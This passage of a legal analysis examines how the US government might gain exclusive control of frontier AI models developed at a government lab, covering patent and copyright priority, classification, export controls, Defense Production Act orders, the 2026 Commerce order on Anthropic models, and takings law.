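- An intelligence authority finds the restriction necessary to protect the security of its activities.
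- The contractor runs an Energy Department facility that works mainly on naval nuclear propulsion or weapons.

The government wouldn't need any of these exceptions for a large company at an Energy Department lab, because it would own the company's inventions by default. Under 42 U.S.C. 2182, it owns inventions useful in producing or using nuclear material or atomic energy. Under 42 U.S.C. 5908, it owns inventions made under the department's other contracts. The department can waive title if it finds that a waiver would best serve the public interest, and it has often done so to encourage companies to commercialize what its labs discover.

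Who owns the operator's inventions therefore depends on which patent clause applies. A for-profit operator without a waiver would work under 970.5227-11, and the government would own its inventions. With an advance waiver, the clause would be 970.5227-12, and the operator could choose to keep title. If OpenAI set up the operator as a nonprofit, 970.5227-10 would apply, and the operator could generally keep title unless an exception removed that right. At a Defense Department lab, the starting point would be the large-business clause 252.227-7038, titled "Ownership by the Contractor".

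Even where the government takes title to an invention, the company may still be able to license it to its cloud partner. The FAR's clause for government ownership, 52.227-13, leaves the contractor a nonexclusive license that extends to its US subsidiaries and to affiliates in the same corporate structure. The contractor may also sublicense the invention to anyone it already had a legal duty to license when it won the contract. If OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft already covered future inventions when the site's contract began in January 2028, OpenAI could sublicense a government-owned invention to Microsoft.

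An agency can revoke the contractor's license only as far as necessary to get the invention into practical use quickly. The clause defines practical use partly by whether the public can get the invention's benefits, and keeping a training method secret is nearly the opposite of that. To exclude Microsoft, the government would have to remove the sublicensing language before signing the contract.

Patent clauses can also cover ideas that predate the contract. An invention counts as made under the contract if the contractor conceived it or first put it into practice during the work. If an OpenAI researcher thought of a training method in 2027 and first got it working at the site in 2029, the government could have a claim to it, although OpenAI might already have licensed it to Microsoft.

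### Copyright: the earlier license usually wins

Under section 205(e) of the Copyright Act (17 U.S.C. 205(e)), a written nonexclusive license prevails over a later transfer of copyright ownership if the owner or the owner's agent signed the license before the transfer. The license holder doesn't have to register it. If OpenAI sold the government its whole copyright in Model A in 2028, Microsoft could therefore keep using the model under its license through 2032. This assumes that copyright protects weights, which courts haven't settled. If it doesn't, priority would depend on contracts and secrecy.

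The rule is harder to apply to Model B. The government would do best to own the model from the moment it exists, but copyright law makes that difficult. A company that writes software under contract is normally the first owner of its employees' work, even if the customer pays. A customer can count as the author of certain commissioned works, such as translations and contributions to films, but software isn't on that list. The operator would therefore usually own Model B before the government did, if only for an instant. Microsoft could argue that its license, which OpenAI signed years before, attached to the model in that instant and survived the transfer to the government.

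The government would have a good argument that Microsoft has no license to Model B if the operator were a new subsidiary. Section 205(e) protects a license signed by the owner of the rights or its authorized agent, and a company formed in 2027 couldn't have signed an agreement in 2025 or 2026. OpenAI's promise to make its affiliates grant licenses isn't a license from the subsidiary. On this argument, Microsoft would instead have a claim against OpenAI for breaking that promise. The argument would be weaker if the subsidiary later joined the agreement, or if OpenAI first assigned it technology that Microsoft already had a license to.

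An exclusive license would follow a different rule, because the Copyright Act treats it as a transfer of ownership. The earlier of two conflicting transfers generally wins if its holder recorded it in time, but a later buyer who paid in good faith and recorded first can sometimes win. Microsoft's current license is nonexclusive, so Microsoft doesn't need to record it, and a government lawyer who searched the Copyright Office's records might not find it.

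### Patents and trade secrets

Someone who buys a patent generally takes it subject to existing licenses, even if the buyer didn't know about them, because a seller can't transfer more than it owns. In *Datatreasury v. Wells Fargo* (2008), the federal appeals court for patent cases confirmed this rule but held that some of the old owner's other promises, such as an agreement to arbitrate disputes, don't bind the buyer.

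Whether a contract assigns title immediately or only promises to assign it later can decide who owns an invention, as *Stanford v. Roche* (2011) shows. A Stanford researcher had agreed to assign his inventions to the university. While learning a technique at a company called Cetus, he signed a second document under which he "do[es] hereby assign" his inventions there to Cetus. Federal money had supported some of the later work, and Stanford argued that Bayh-Dole gave it title automatically. The appeals court held that the immediate assignment to Cetus defeated the earlier promise to Stanford, and the Supreme Court agreed that Bayh-Dole didn't change this. Roche, which had acquired the relevant business from Cetus, kept its interest in the patents.

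The Supreme Court contrasted Bayh-Dole with laws that give title directly to the government, including both of the Energy Department's. This favors putting a lab under that department. If title to an invention vests in the United States when the operator makes it, OpenAI never owns the invention, and an earlier license from OpenAI should not cover it. Microsoft would then have to rely on any sublicense that the government's own patent clause preserved. Under the FAR's government-ownership clause, by contrast, the contractor "shall assign" title, which reads more like Stanford's promise to assign than Cetus's assignment.

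Trade secrets have no register and no equivalent of section 205(e). The law protects their owners against people who obtain, use or disclose them improperly, and a company that learned a secret under a valid license did nothing improper. If OpenAI taught Microsoft a training method in 2026 and sold all its rights in the method to the government in 2028, Microsoft could keep using the method as its agreement allowed. The government could enforce any duty of confidentiality that OpenAI had transferred to it, but couldn't add a new restriction on its own.

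The government would be in a better position with Model B, because Microsoft would never have received the weights.

### Who may hold, use and exclude

The table applies if the contract requires delivery of both models and OpenAI is the operator's parent. The last column applies if the contract also gives the government ownership of Model B and bars the operator from using or releasing it without permission.

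| Party | Model A | Model B under the FAR's general clause | Model B under ownership and a release ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | May hold and use a copy within the contract's limits; cannot exclude OpenAI or Microsoft | May hold it and use it for any purpose; cannot exclude OpenAI or its licensees | May hold and use it; can exclude OpenAI, and Microsoft too unless an earlier license reaches the model |
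| OpenAI and its operator | May hold, use and license it; can exclude people without a license | May hold, use and license it; cannot exclude anyone the government lets in | May hold and use it only for the government's work, unless the government agrees to more |
| Microsoft | May use it through 2032; cannot exclude the government | May use it if its license covers the model; has no copy unless OpenAI delivers one | Probably no right to hold or use it; could argue that its license attached before the government took ownership |

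If Model B still contains Model A's weights, the government's rights in the last column also depend on its license to that part.

If Anthropic ran the site, it could put Model B on Amazon's and Google's platforms under the general clause but not under the ownership terms.

### When the operator has promised the same rights twice

OpenAI can give Microsoft and the government nonexclusive licenses to the same model, so many apparent conflicts between their rights would not be real. A conflict would arise if OpenAI promised the government that nobody else has rights in a model.

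Suppose OpenAI promises the government sole rights in Model A in the January 2028 contract. OpenAI can't keep that promise while Microsoft's license lasts. The government would get whatever rights OpenAI had left, and it could sue for breach or end the contract. If OpenAI knew its statement about those rights was false when it claimed payment, it might also face triple damages under the False Claims Act. None of this would give the government exclusive control, because Microsoft wasn't a party to the contract and could keep using Model A.

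The standard clauses don't offer much more. Under the special works clause, the operator must cover the government's liability if using the delivered data violates someone's copyright or trade secrets, but it doesn't have to compensate the government for a rival's lawful use of the model. If an operator fails to report inventions under the government-ownership patent clause, the contracting officer can withhold at most $50,000 or 5 percent of the contract, whichever is less, until it complies. That wouldn't deter the operator of a frontier lab that costs billions of dollars.

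If OpenAI had promised Model B to Microsoft before agreeing that the government would own it, the result might depend on the wording of OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. If the agreement says that OpenAI "hereby licenses" future models, Microsoft can argue that its license took effect as soon as Model B existed. If OpenAI only agreed to grant licenses later, the government would have a stronger claim to take the model free of Microsoft's rights, and Microsoft would probably have to seek money from OpenAI. But courts sometimes hold a buyer to a seller's earlier promise if the buyer knew about it, and the government would struggle to claim that it didn't know about Microsoft's license.

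The required paperwork might not reveal others' rights to OpenAI's models. According to a February 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026), companies that bid on certain contracts must list any data they would give the government with less than unlimited rights. OpenAI could complete that list accurately by naming Model A as private technology. It wouldn't have to disclose who else held a license to Model A, or whether it had promised anyone its future models, unless the contracting officer asked for the agreements.

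## Can secrecy rules, export controls or priority orders keep a partner out?

Classification could keep a cloud partner from receiving Model B, even if the partner had a license. It would do little to keep Model A from the partner, which would already have a copy that the government couldn't classify. Patent secrecy orders, export controls and priority orders are weaker still. None of them gives the government a clear power to make an American company delete a model that it holds lawfully and uses in the United States.

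These powers govern disclosure, exports and the order of deliveries without changing ownership or licenses. If the government shut a partner out, the partner would still have whatever remained of its license when the restriction ended.

| Power | Legal basis | Who decides | What it covers | Effect on a US company that already has a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Executive Order 13526; the Atomic Energy Act for nuclear data | Officials with classification authority; the Energy Department for nuclear data | Information that the government owns, produces or controls; nuclear weapons data whoever created it | None on Model A, unless it contains nuclear weapons data |
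| Secrecy order | 35 U.S.C. 181 | The Commissioner for Patents, at an agency's request | Inventions in patent applications | May use an invention it already knew about but not publish it |
| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | The Commerce Department | Transfers abroad and to foreign nationals | May keep and use its copy in the United States |
| Priority order | Defense Production Act, 50 U.S.C. 4511 | The President, who has delegated the power to several departments | Goods and services for national defense | Must fill government orders first; no clear duty to stop using its copy |

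### What the government can classify

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, governs most classified information. An official can classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. The information must also fall into one of the order's categories, which include scientific and technological matters relating to national security. The official must also be able to describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably cause.

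Model B would easily meet the first condition, because the operator would produce it for the government under contract. That would be true even if OpenAI's subsidiary owned the model, so classification could still help a government that had failed to secure ownership. A model that could break into well-defended networks would probably meet the other conditions too. If the operator trained Model B on secret files, the weights would probably need the same classification as the files anyway, because models can memorize and repeat passages of their training data.

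Microsoft might object that the order forbids officials from classifying information to restrain competition. But it would have to show that this was their motive, and courts rarely overrule the executive branch on what would harm national security.

OpenAI would have created Model A with its own money and would be selling it to the public. The government couldn't classify the commercial model by installing a licensed copy on its servers, even in a secret building, because that wouldn't give it control of the model. The order defines control as the power of the agency that originated information to regulate access to it. The government could classify the questions its analysts put to Model A, or a version it had retrained on secret files.

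The government should settle Model B's classification before training starts. Contracts for secret work normally come with a guide to what is classified, and the guide could name the weights, the intermediate copies and the training logs. If the operator sent OpenAI an unclassified early copy and OpenAI passed it to Microsoft, the government would have a much harder case. The Espionage Act (18 U.S.C. 793) makes it a crime to keep national defense information without authorization, but Microsoft could answer that it received the copy under a valid license before anyone classified it.

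Classification would leave Microsoft's license in force but make it unlawful for OpenAI to deliver the model, which would probably be a good defense if Microsoft sued for a copy. Officials normally classify information for up to 10 years but can choose as many as 25, so a classification that began in mid-2030 could easily outlast a license that ends in 2032.

The same power would limit how the company could use what it learned at the site. If the government classified a training method the staff discovered there, they couldn't use it in OpenAI's commercial models. But the order bars the government from classifying basic scientific research that isn't clearly related to national security, which might include a general way to train models with less computing power.

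### Nuclear data

The Atomic Energy Act creates a separate category, restricted data, which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (such as plutonium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Restricted data is secret from the moment it exists, without an official having to classify it, and the act does not require that the government own or produce it. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a judge temporarily stopped a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, although the writer said he had relied on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after others published similar material.

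A general AI model wouldn't automatically be restricted data, because most of what it has learned has nothing to do with nuclear weapons. A version that Los Alamos retrained on weapons designs almost certainly would be, because its weights might reproduce those designs.

Model A would be a harder case if it could work out a usable nuclear weapon design from public physics. The Energy Department could then argue that the weights contain data "concerning" weapon design. This is one of the few arguments that would apply to a private copy at Microsoft. But if it succeeded, holding any other copy without clearance would also be illegal, including the copies that serve ordinary customers. The department would more likely press the company to block nuclear questions.

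### Clearances and need-to-know

Under Executive Order 13526, people may see classified information only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need to know, which means they need the specific information to perform or assist in an authorized government function. Microsoft employees who wanted Model B for a commercial product wouldn't meet that last condition, even if they had clearances.

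The need-to-know rule matters because clearances alone wouldn't exclude the cloud partners. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already run cloud services that the government has approved for secret and top-secret work. In 2022 the Pentagon hired all three, along with Oracle, to provide cloud services at every classification level. If the lab needed more computing capacity than its building could hold, one of these companies would be an obvious supplier.

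If one of them hosted Model B, some of its cleared engineers would need access to the machines that held the weights. By law, they could do only the work the contract required and couldn't tell the company's product teams what they had seen. This legal barrier is strong, but it depends on compliance by people who work for a competitor of the lab's operator. The government could reduce the risk by holding the encryption keys itself or by keeping training at its own site.

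### Secrecy orders on patent applications

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defense agencies may inspect patent applications whose publication might harm national security. If an agency concludes that it would, the Commissioner for Patents must withhold the patent and order the applicant to keep the invention secret, even if the government has no property interest in it. An order lasts up to a year at a time, or longer during a war or declared national emergency. Anyone who knowingly violates an order can be imprisoned for up to two years.

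OpenAI could avoid such an order on a training method by not applying for a patent. Even if it did apply, the standard order would bar disclosure only to people who didn't already know about the invention, so Microsoft's engineers could keep using a method that OpenAI had taught them. The order could stop OpenAI from teaching them a new method. It wouldn't cover Model B's weights, because the patent application would describe the method without including the finished model.

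### Why export controls don't stop domestic use

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which goods, software and technology need a license to leave the United States. Giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the country also counts as an export, unless the person is a permanent resident or has asylum. A transfer from OpenAI to Microsoft in Virginia is not an export, because both are American companies. The "in-country" transfers that the regulations control are transfers within a foreign country.

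If Commerce put strict controls on a model's weights, Microsoft would have to keep the weights out of its foreign data centers and away from many of its foreign engineers. It would lose foreign customers if the controls also covered remote access. It could still run the model in the United States with American staff.

Commerce can impose a control privately by sending a company an "is informed" letter, telling it that it now needs a license for a certain activity. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular parties in China. In June 2026 the department used one to control an AI model.

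### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before exporting or transferring two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, or giving any foreign person access to them. Fable is a version of Mythos with extra guardrails for public use. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those employed by Anthropic in the United States.

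The government believed that someone had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's guardrails. Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026) that the warning came from Amazon. Anthropic disputed the finding in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), saying the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

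The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It didn't forbid Americans to use the models, but the company couldn't block only foreign nationals at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. AWS said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. Customers who used Fable through Amazon therefore lost access to it, as Anthropic's direct customers did, but they could still use older Claude models.

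On 26 June, Commerce relaxed the order to let certain trusted partners and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, and to let Anthropic's own foreign employees work with it again. On 30 June, it lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned worldwide the next day with new filters for harmful cybersecurity requests, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*. Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is.

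The order shows that export controls can interrupt a partner's domestic sales, but it did so only because Anthropic couldn't tell users apart by nationality. With a few months' notice, Anthropic might have checked nationality and kept serving Americans. Nothing in the reported terms required Amazon to delete the weights, and Amazon presumably kept them, since the interruption was short.

The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce relied on its authority over emerging technologies and on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely isn't an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress was also considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce didn't have it. Legion LegalTech,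 a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, but Commerce lifted it within weeks, apparently before any court had ruled on these questions.

An "is informed" letter imposes an export license requirement on the company that receives it. Microsoft runs OpenAI models under its own license from OpenAI. To restrict exports of an OpenAI model, Commerce would therefore probably have to send letters to both companies or publish a general rule.

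The White House also asked OpenAI, without issuing an order, to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners. OpenAI agreed but objected to the practice as a long-term default. A request to OpenAI wouldn't bind Microsoft, but Microsoft is a large government contractor and might well comply if it received a request itself.

### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

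The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President require companies to accept contracts for national defense and perform them before their other work. The law defines national defense to include military and energy production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), a critical overview for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that presidents of both parties have kept expanding the definition to justify subsidies for favored industries. The President has delegated the power over most industrial goods and services to the Commerce Department, which authorizes the Defense Department and other agencies to place the orders.

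A priority order puts the government ahead of other customers but doesn't remove them. If an order required OpenAI to finish Model B before a commercial model, Microsoft might get the commercial model late, but the order wouldn't end its license to either model. The government could also use a priority order on a cloud partner to get computing capacity ahead of the partner's other customers.

Lawyers disagree about whether the government could use such an order to obtain a model's weights. Those who think it could point first to the statute, which covers "materials, services, and facilities" and defines materials to include products and related technical information. The statute also lets the President require any person capable of performing a contract to accept it, and an AI company is plainly capable of copying its model onto a government computer.

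An AI company could contest a priority order under Commerce's regulations. A supplier may reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or for something it makes only for itself and hasn't sold in the past two years. It may also reject a customer that won't accept its regular terms of sale. AI companies mostly sell access to their models and keep the weights, and they don't sell their internal models. A company could also argue that an order to remove a model's safeguards would require a new product, and that the Defense Production Act doesn't let the government design one. OpenAI might struggle to claim that it never supplies weights, because it almost certainly installed a copy of o3 at Los Alamos. Commerce could also change its regulations, since the Defense Production Act doesn't contain these exceptions.

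In February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the Pentagon had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the company drop its restrictions on military use of Claude. The Pentagon isn't known to have issued such an order, so courts haven't had to decide whether it could. In June President Trump invoked the act for munitions, but CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reported that he used a section on voluntary agreements between companies and the government.

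A separate power in the act comes closer to letting the government keep a partner out. The President may allocate materials and services, and Commerce's regulations let the department direct a company to take or refrain from taking certain actions. The government could try to direct OpenAI not to deliver Model B to anyone else. But before using this power to control general distribution in the civilian market, it would have to show that the item was scarce, critical and essential to national defense. A company can copy a finished model at almost no cost, so the government would have trouble showing that the model was scarce, though computing capacity would fit the test much better.

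Congress has usually renewed most of the act's powers for only a few years at a time. A government that planned to use priority orders in 2028 would need the power to issue them to be in force then.

### Protection from contract claims

The act could help an AI company more than it would hurt a cloud partner. Under 50 U.S.C. 4557, nobody is liable for damages or penalties for anything they do or fail to do that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order under the act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. If OpenAI delivered a model to Microsoft six months late because it had to fill a government order first, Microsoft couldn't collect damages for the delay.

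A federal appeals court read this protection broadly in *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976). McDonnell Douglas had delivered airliners late during the Vietnam War because the government wanted military equipment first. The court held that the protection could apply even when officials used informal pressure instead of formal priority orders.

The protection covers only compliance with an order, and OpenAI would probably have negotiated the lab contract voluntarily. If OpenAI broke a promise to Microsoft by agreeing to give the government ownership of Model B, calling the contract a priority order might not help if a court decided that OpenAI had chosen those terms itself. A formal order requiring the exclusive terms would protect OpenAI better, although the government's authority to require them would be open to question.

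The Supreme Court held in *Hercules v. United States* (1996) that the section gives companies a defense against claims but no right to have the government reimburse their losses. The section wouldn't take away Microsoft's license either. Whether the government would owe Microsoft anything is a separate constitutional question.

The government could also use the act to demand information. President Biden used this power in a 2023 order that required developers to report on their most powerful models, and President Trump revoked the order in 2025. The same power might let an agency see Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI before the agency signed a lab contract.

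### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In 2026 the Defense Department also used an opposite kind of power, one that keeps a company's products out of government work. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The department then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, after the company had insisted on limits on how the government could use Claude. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) dates the formal designations to March.

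The courts have split on the two designations. In August a federal court in California struck down the one under 10 U.S.C. 3252 and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out. On 25 September a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold the other, which rests on 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The panel held that the government didn't have to show malice, and gave weight to the fact that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory update it.

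The California injunction still shields Anthropic, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback* reported, but only from the designation under the first statute. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) advises contractors to treat the FASCSA designation as an active requirement.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by then, so the designation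 remained in force.

The designation affects Amazon, Google and Microsoft as government contractors. If their contracts include the relevant clauses, they may have to find and report any use of Claude in government work, and stop it if the Pentagon tells them to. They can still host Claude, hold its weights and sell it to commercial customers. But Anthropic warned investors that the government's actions could hurt its relationships with partners and customers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

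The designation would be a larger obstacle to hiring Anthropic to operate a Defense Department lab. The panel treated the company's power to change its own model as a risk, and an operator that trained Model B would have at least as much power over that model. The department kept using Anthropic's government model after the designation, and could presumably withdraw the designation to hire Anthropic. But withdrawing it wouldn't affect what Amazon and Google may do with Claude.

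## Could the government take a partner's rights, and what would it owe?

The government could take a cloud partner's rights in a model if Congress authorized it, but it would owe the partner only for the rights it took. It might owe Microsoft billions of dollars if it took over Microsoft's license for its own use, but might owe it nothing if it instead took Model B from OpenAI, even though the license would then have nothing to apply to.

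The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Lynch v. United States* (1934), the U.S. Supreme Court held that contracts are property, whether the party that owes performance is a private person, a state or the United States. Microsoft's license is therefore property. National defense is plainly a public use, so a dispute would mostly be about whether the government had the authority to act and whether it had taken anything.

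### The need for a law

A president can't seize private property just because the country needs it. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the seizure was unlawful because neither Congress nor the Constitution had authorized it.

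No current law plainly lets a president take a license to an AI model. The Defense Production Act once included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953, and the general condemnation laws mostly concern land. During the First World War, a 1917 law explicitly let the President "modify, suspend, cancel, or requisition" contracts for ships and ship materials, and required just compensation. An owner who thought the government's offer too low could take 75 percent of it and sue for the rest of what was owed. A government that wanted a partner's rights would do best to have Congress pass a similar law for AI.

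Under such a law, a court would also normally let the seizure go ahead and leave the partner to sue for money in the Court of Federal Claims. The government could then control the model while the two sides argued about the price. Without the law, the partner could ask a court to stop the seizure, as the steel companies did.

### The steel buyer and the ship buyer

Two Supreme Court cases from the First World War mark the difference between taking a contract and making it worthless.

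The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the steel buyer, Omnia, in *Omnia Commercial Company, Inc. v. United States* (1923). Omnia had the right to buy steel plate from the Allegheny Steel Company below the market price. In October 1917, before Allegheny had delivered any, the government requisitioned all the plate the company would make in 1918. It told Allegheny not to fill Omnia's order and threatened to take over the plant if it tried. Omnia put its loss at $990,000.

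The Court agreed that Omnia's contract was property but held that the government hadn't taken it. The government had dealt only with Allegheny and had taken its steel. If Allegheny had disobeyed, the government would have enforced the requisition law, not Omnia's contract. The government also owed Allegheny just compensation for the steel rather than the price Omnia had negotiated. The order had ended Omnia's contract without giving the government the benefit of it. "Frustration and appropriation are essentially different things," the Court wrote. The Court also worried that under the opposite rule, the government would have had to pay everyone who had a contract with any of the railroads, shipyards and factories it had taken over during the war.

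The ship buyer won a year later, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brooks-Scanlon Corporation v. United States* (1924). Brooks-Scanlon had contracted to buy a freighter for $831,630. By August 1917 it had paid the builder about half, and the ship was about 19 percent complete. A government corporation then requisitioned the ship, ordered the builder to finish it under the existing contract and paid only the remaining installments. The government got the benefit of Brooks-Scanlon's payments, its plans and a price set before wartime inflation.

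The government argued that the steel case settled the matter. The Court disagreed, because the government had put itself "in the shoes of" the buyer and used the contract. In the steel case, by contrast, no particular steel had yet been set aside for Omnia, and the Court considered the purchase price unpaid. (Omnia's lawyers said its founders had in effect paid for the discount by selling Allegheny a mill's worth of equipment and land.)

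Courts still follow the steel case. After the September 11 attacks, Congress made airport screening a federal job, and a private screening company lost its contracts with airlines. In *Huntleigh USA v. United States* (2008), a federal appeals court held that the government had taken over the work but not the contracts, so it owed the company nothing.

### Which case a license resembles

The government could deal with Microsoft's license in several ways, and what it owed would depend on which it chose.

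A law could transfer Microsoft's license to the government, which could then use it to get models from OpenAI on Microsoft's terms. This would closely resemble the ship case, because the government would be using a bargain that Microsoft had made and would owe Microsoft the bargain's value. But the government has little reason to do this, since OpenAI can now license its models to the government directly.

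The government could take the model from OpenAI through a law that transferred Model B to the United States and barred everyone else from using it. OpenAI would have a strong claim to compensation if it had owned the model. Microsoft would be in Omnia's position, because the government would have dealt only with OpenAI and wouldn't be using Microsoft's license.

Microsoft's best answer would be *Armstrong v. United States* (1960). After a shipbuilder defaulted, the government took title to its unfinished boats, and the builder's unpaid suppliers could no longer enforce their liens on them. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking of the liens. But a lien is a claim on a particular thing, while courts usually treat a non-exclusive license as the owner's promise not to sue. Microsoft could make the comparison more easily for Model A, which it already runs, than for a Model B it has never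 received.

The government could also cancel the license by name and order Microsoft to delete its copies. The outcome here is the hardest to predict because, in the ship case, the U.S. Supreme Court expressly declined to decide what the government would owe for canceling a contract without taking it over. Even if the government had to pay, it might not owe lost profits. Under the same 1917 law, the Court had held that a company whose government contract was canceled couldn't recover the profits it had expected.

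The government would argue that it had ended the license without taking it for itself, and that Congress often passes laws that make existing contracts unlawful. For example, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on free rail travel that ended passes a railroad had already promised. Microsoft could answer that the ban applied to every interstate railroad and gave the government nothing, while a law aimed at one company's license would give the government the exclusive control of the model that the license had prevented.

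Since *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), courts have usually judged such restrictions by weighing the owner's economic loss, the expectations on which it invested, and the character of the government's action. Microsoft would probably have a fairly strong claim under that test if the law singled it out. Its claim would be weaker if the law banned every company from running models above some level of danger, even if Microsoft lost just as much.

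Finally, the government could leave the license alone and only bar OpenAI from delivering Model B. The steel case fits almost exactly, because Microsoft would lose a product it had not yet received. Amazon's lost sales of Fable 5 in June 2026 were a similar loss. If OpenAI withheld Model B to comply with a Defense Production Act order, the act would probably also shield OpenAI from Microsoft's claim, leaving Microsoft to bear the loss.

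So the government could probably keep Model B from Microsoft without owing it compensation. It would be much more likely to owe compensation if it removed Model A from Microsoft's data centers.

### Trade secrets

The Supreme Court extended the takings rule to trade secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to register its pesticides, and it objected to a law that let the agency disclose some of the data and use it to evaluate competitors' products. The Court held that trade secrets are property if state law treats them as property, and that disclosure can destroy their value, which depends on the owner's ability to keep them secret.

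Monsanto's claim to compensation depended on the law in force when it submitted its data. From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company marked as trade secrets, so breaking that guarantee could be a taking. For data submitted later, when the law gave companies notice that the agency might use or disclose it, Monsanto had no such claim.

If the government gave OpenAI's training methods to a rival operator, OpenAI could therefore seek compensation, unless it had reason to expect this from its contract. Microsoft's claim would be weaker, because it has at most a right to use OpenAI's methods and could keep using them after a rival had learned them. A law that barred Microsoft from using methods it had already learned would harm it more. Microsoft could then argue that it had invested in reliance on its agreement with OpenAI, but the government never made Microsoft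 a promise like the one it made to Monsanto.

### Using patents and copyrights without consent

A federal law, 28 U.S.C. 1498, already lets the government use patented inventions and copyrighted works without the owner's permission. The owner can't get a court order to stop the use and can only sue the United States for "reasonable and entire compensation". The same rule covers a contractor that works for the government with its authorization and consent.

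This could help if a lab changed operators. Suppose a new contractor took over the site in 2033 and needed to copy and adapt the parts of Model A that remained in Model B. If copyright protects those parts, the government could authorize the work, and OpenAI would have to sue the United States instead of the contractor. The government might owe a lot, but OpenAI couldn't use its copyright to shut the lab down.

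Section 1498 lets the government use a work but not stop others from using it. Microsoft could keep running Model A, and OpenAI could keep selling it. As a non-exclusive licensee, Microsoft would normally have no claim under the law, because it compensates owners and Microsoft would have lost nothing.

The law also doesn't require a company to deliver anything. If the government had no copy of the weights, permission to infringe the copyright in them would be useless. The law doesn't cover trade secrets either, and those may be the most valuable part of a training method. A company that thought the government had misused its secrets would have to claim a taking or a breach of contract. The government might still have to pay for breaking the terms on which it had received a copy of the weights.

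### When the government has signed a contract itself

Different rules apply if the government breaks its own promise. Under the sovereign acts defense, it isn't liable for breach of contract when the breach results from a law it passed for the general public. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a man bought surplus silk from the Army, and the price fell while a federal embargo on rail shipments of silk delayed delivery. The government owed him nothing because the embargo was a public measure unrelated to his contract.

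The defense failed in *United States v. Winstar* (1996). During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy institutions to take over failing ones by promising that they could count an intangible asset called supervisory goodwill toward their required capital. Congress ended that accounting treatment in 1989, and regulators seized some institutions that no longer had enough capital. The Supreme Court held that Congress was free to change the rules, but that the government had to pay damages for breaking its promises. No opinion on the defense had a majority. The lead opinion reasoned that the government can't use the defense when a law's main effect is to release it from its own contracts.

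The government didn't sign Microsoft's license, so it doesn't need the sovereign acts defense against a claim that it interfered with the license. The defense would matter for the lab contract with OpenAI, or for any promise the government made directly to a cloud partner. Suppose the government promised Microsoft that it would leave the company's copy of Model A alone, and Congress later restricted all dangerous models. The government might have a defense if the law was truly general. The government would probably owe damages if the law mostly freed it from that one promise.

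Congress can't break such a promise just to save money. *Lynch* arose after Congress repealed the laws behind life and disability insurance that the government had sold to servicemen during the First World War. The U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress couldn't cancel the policies just to cut spending, though it said the federal police power or some other "paramount power" might justify cancellation. It also held that Congress may withdraw its consent to be sued on a contract without canceling the contract. A partner could therefore have a valid contract with the government but no court in which to enforce it.

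### How Congress ended private patents in atomic energy

Congress has ended private rights in a whole field before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 revoked existing patents useful only for making fissionable material, and prohibited new ones, to secure the government's monopoly on that work, according to the D.C. Circuit's *N. V. Philips' Gloeilampenfabrieken v. Atomic Energy Comm'n* (1963). Patents with other uses lost force only as they applied to production or weapons. The act provided for just compensation for revoked rights and set up a Patent Compensation Board to decide the amount.

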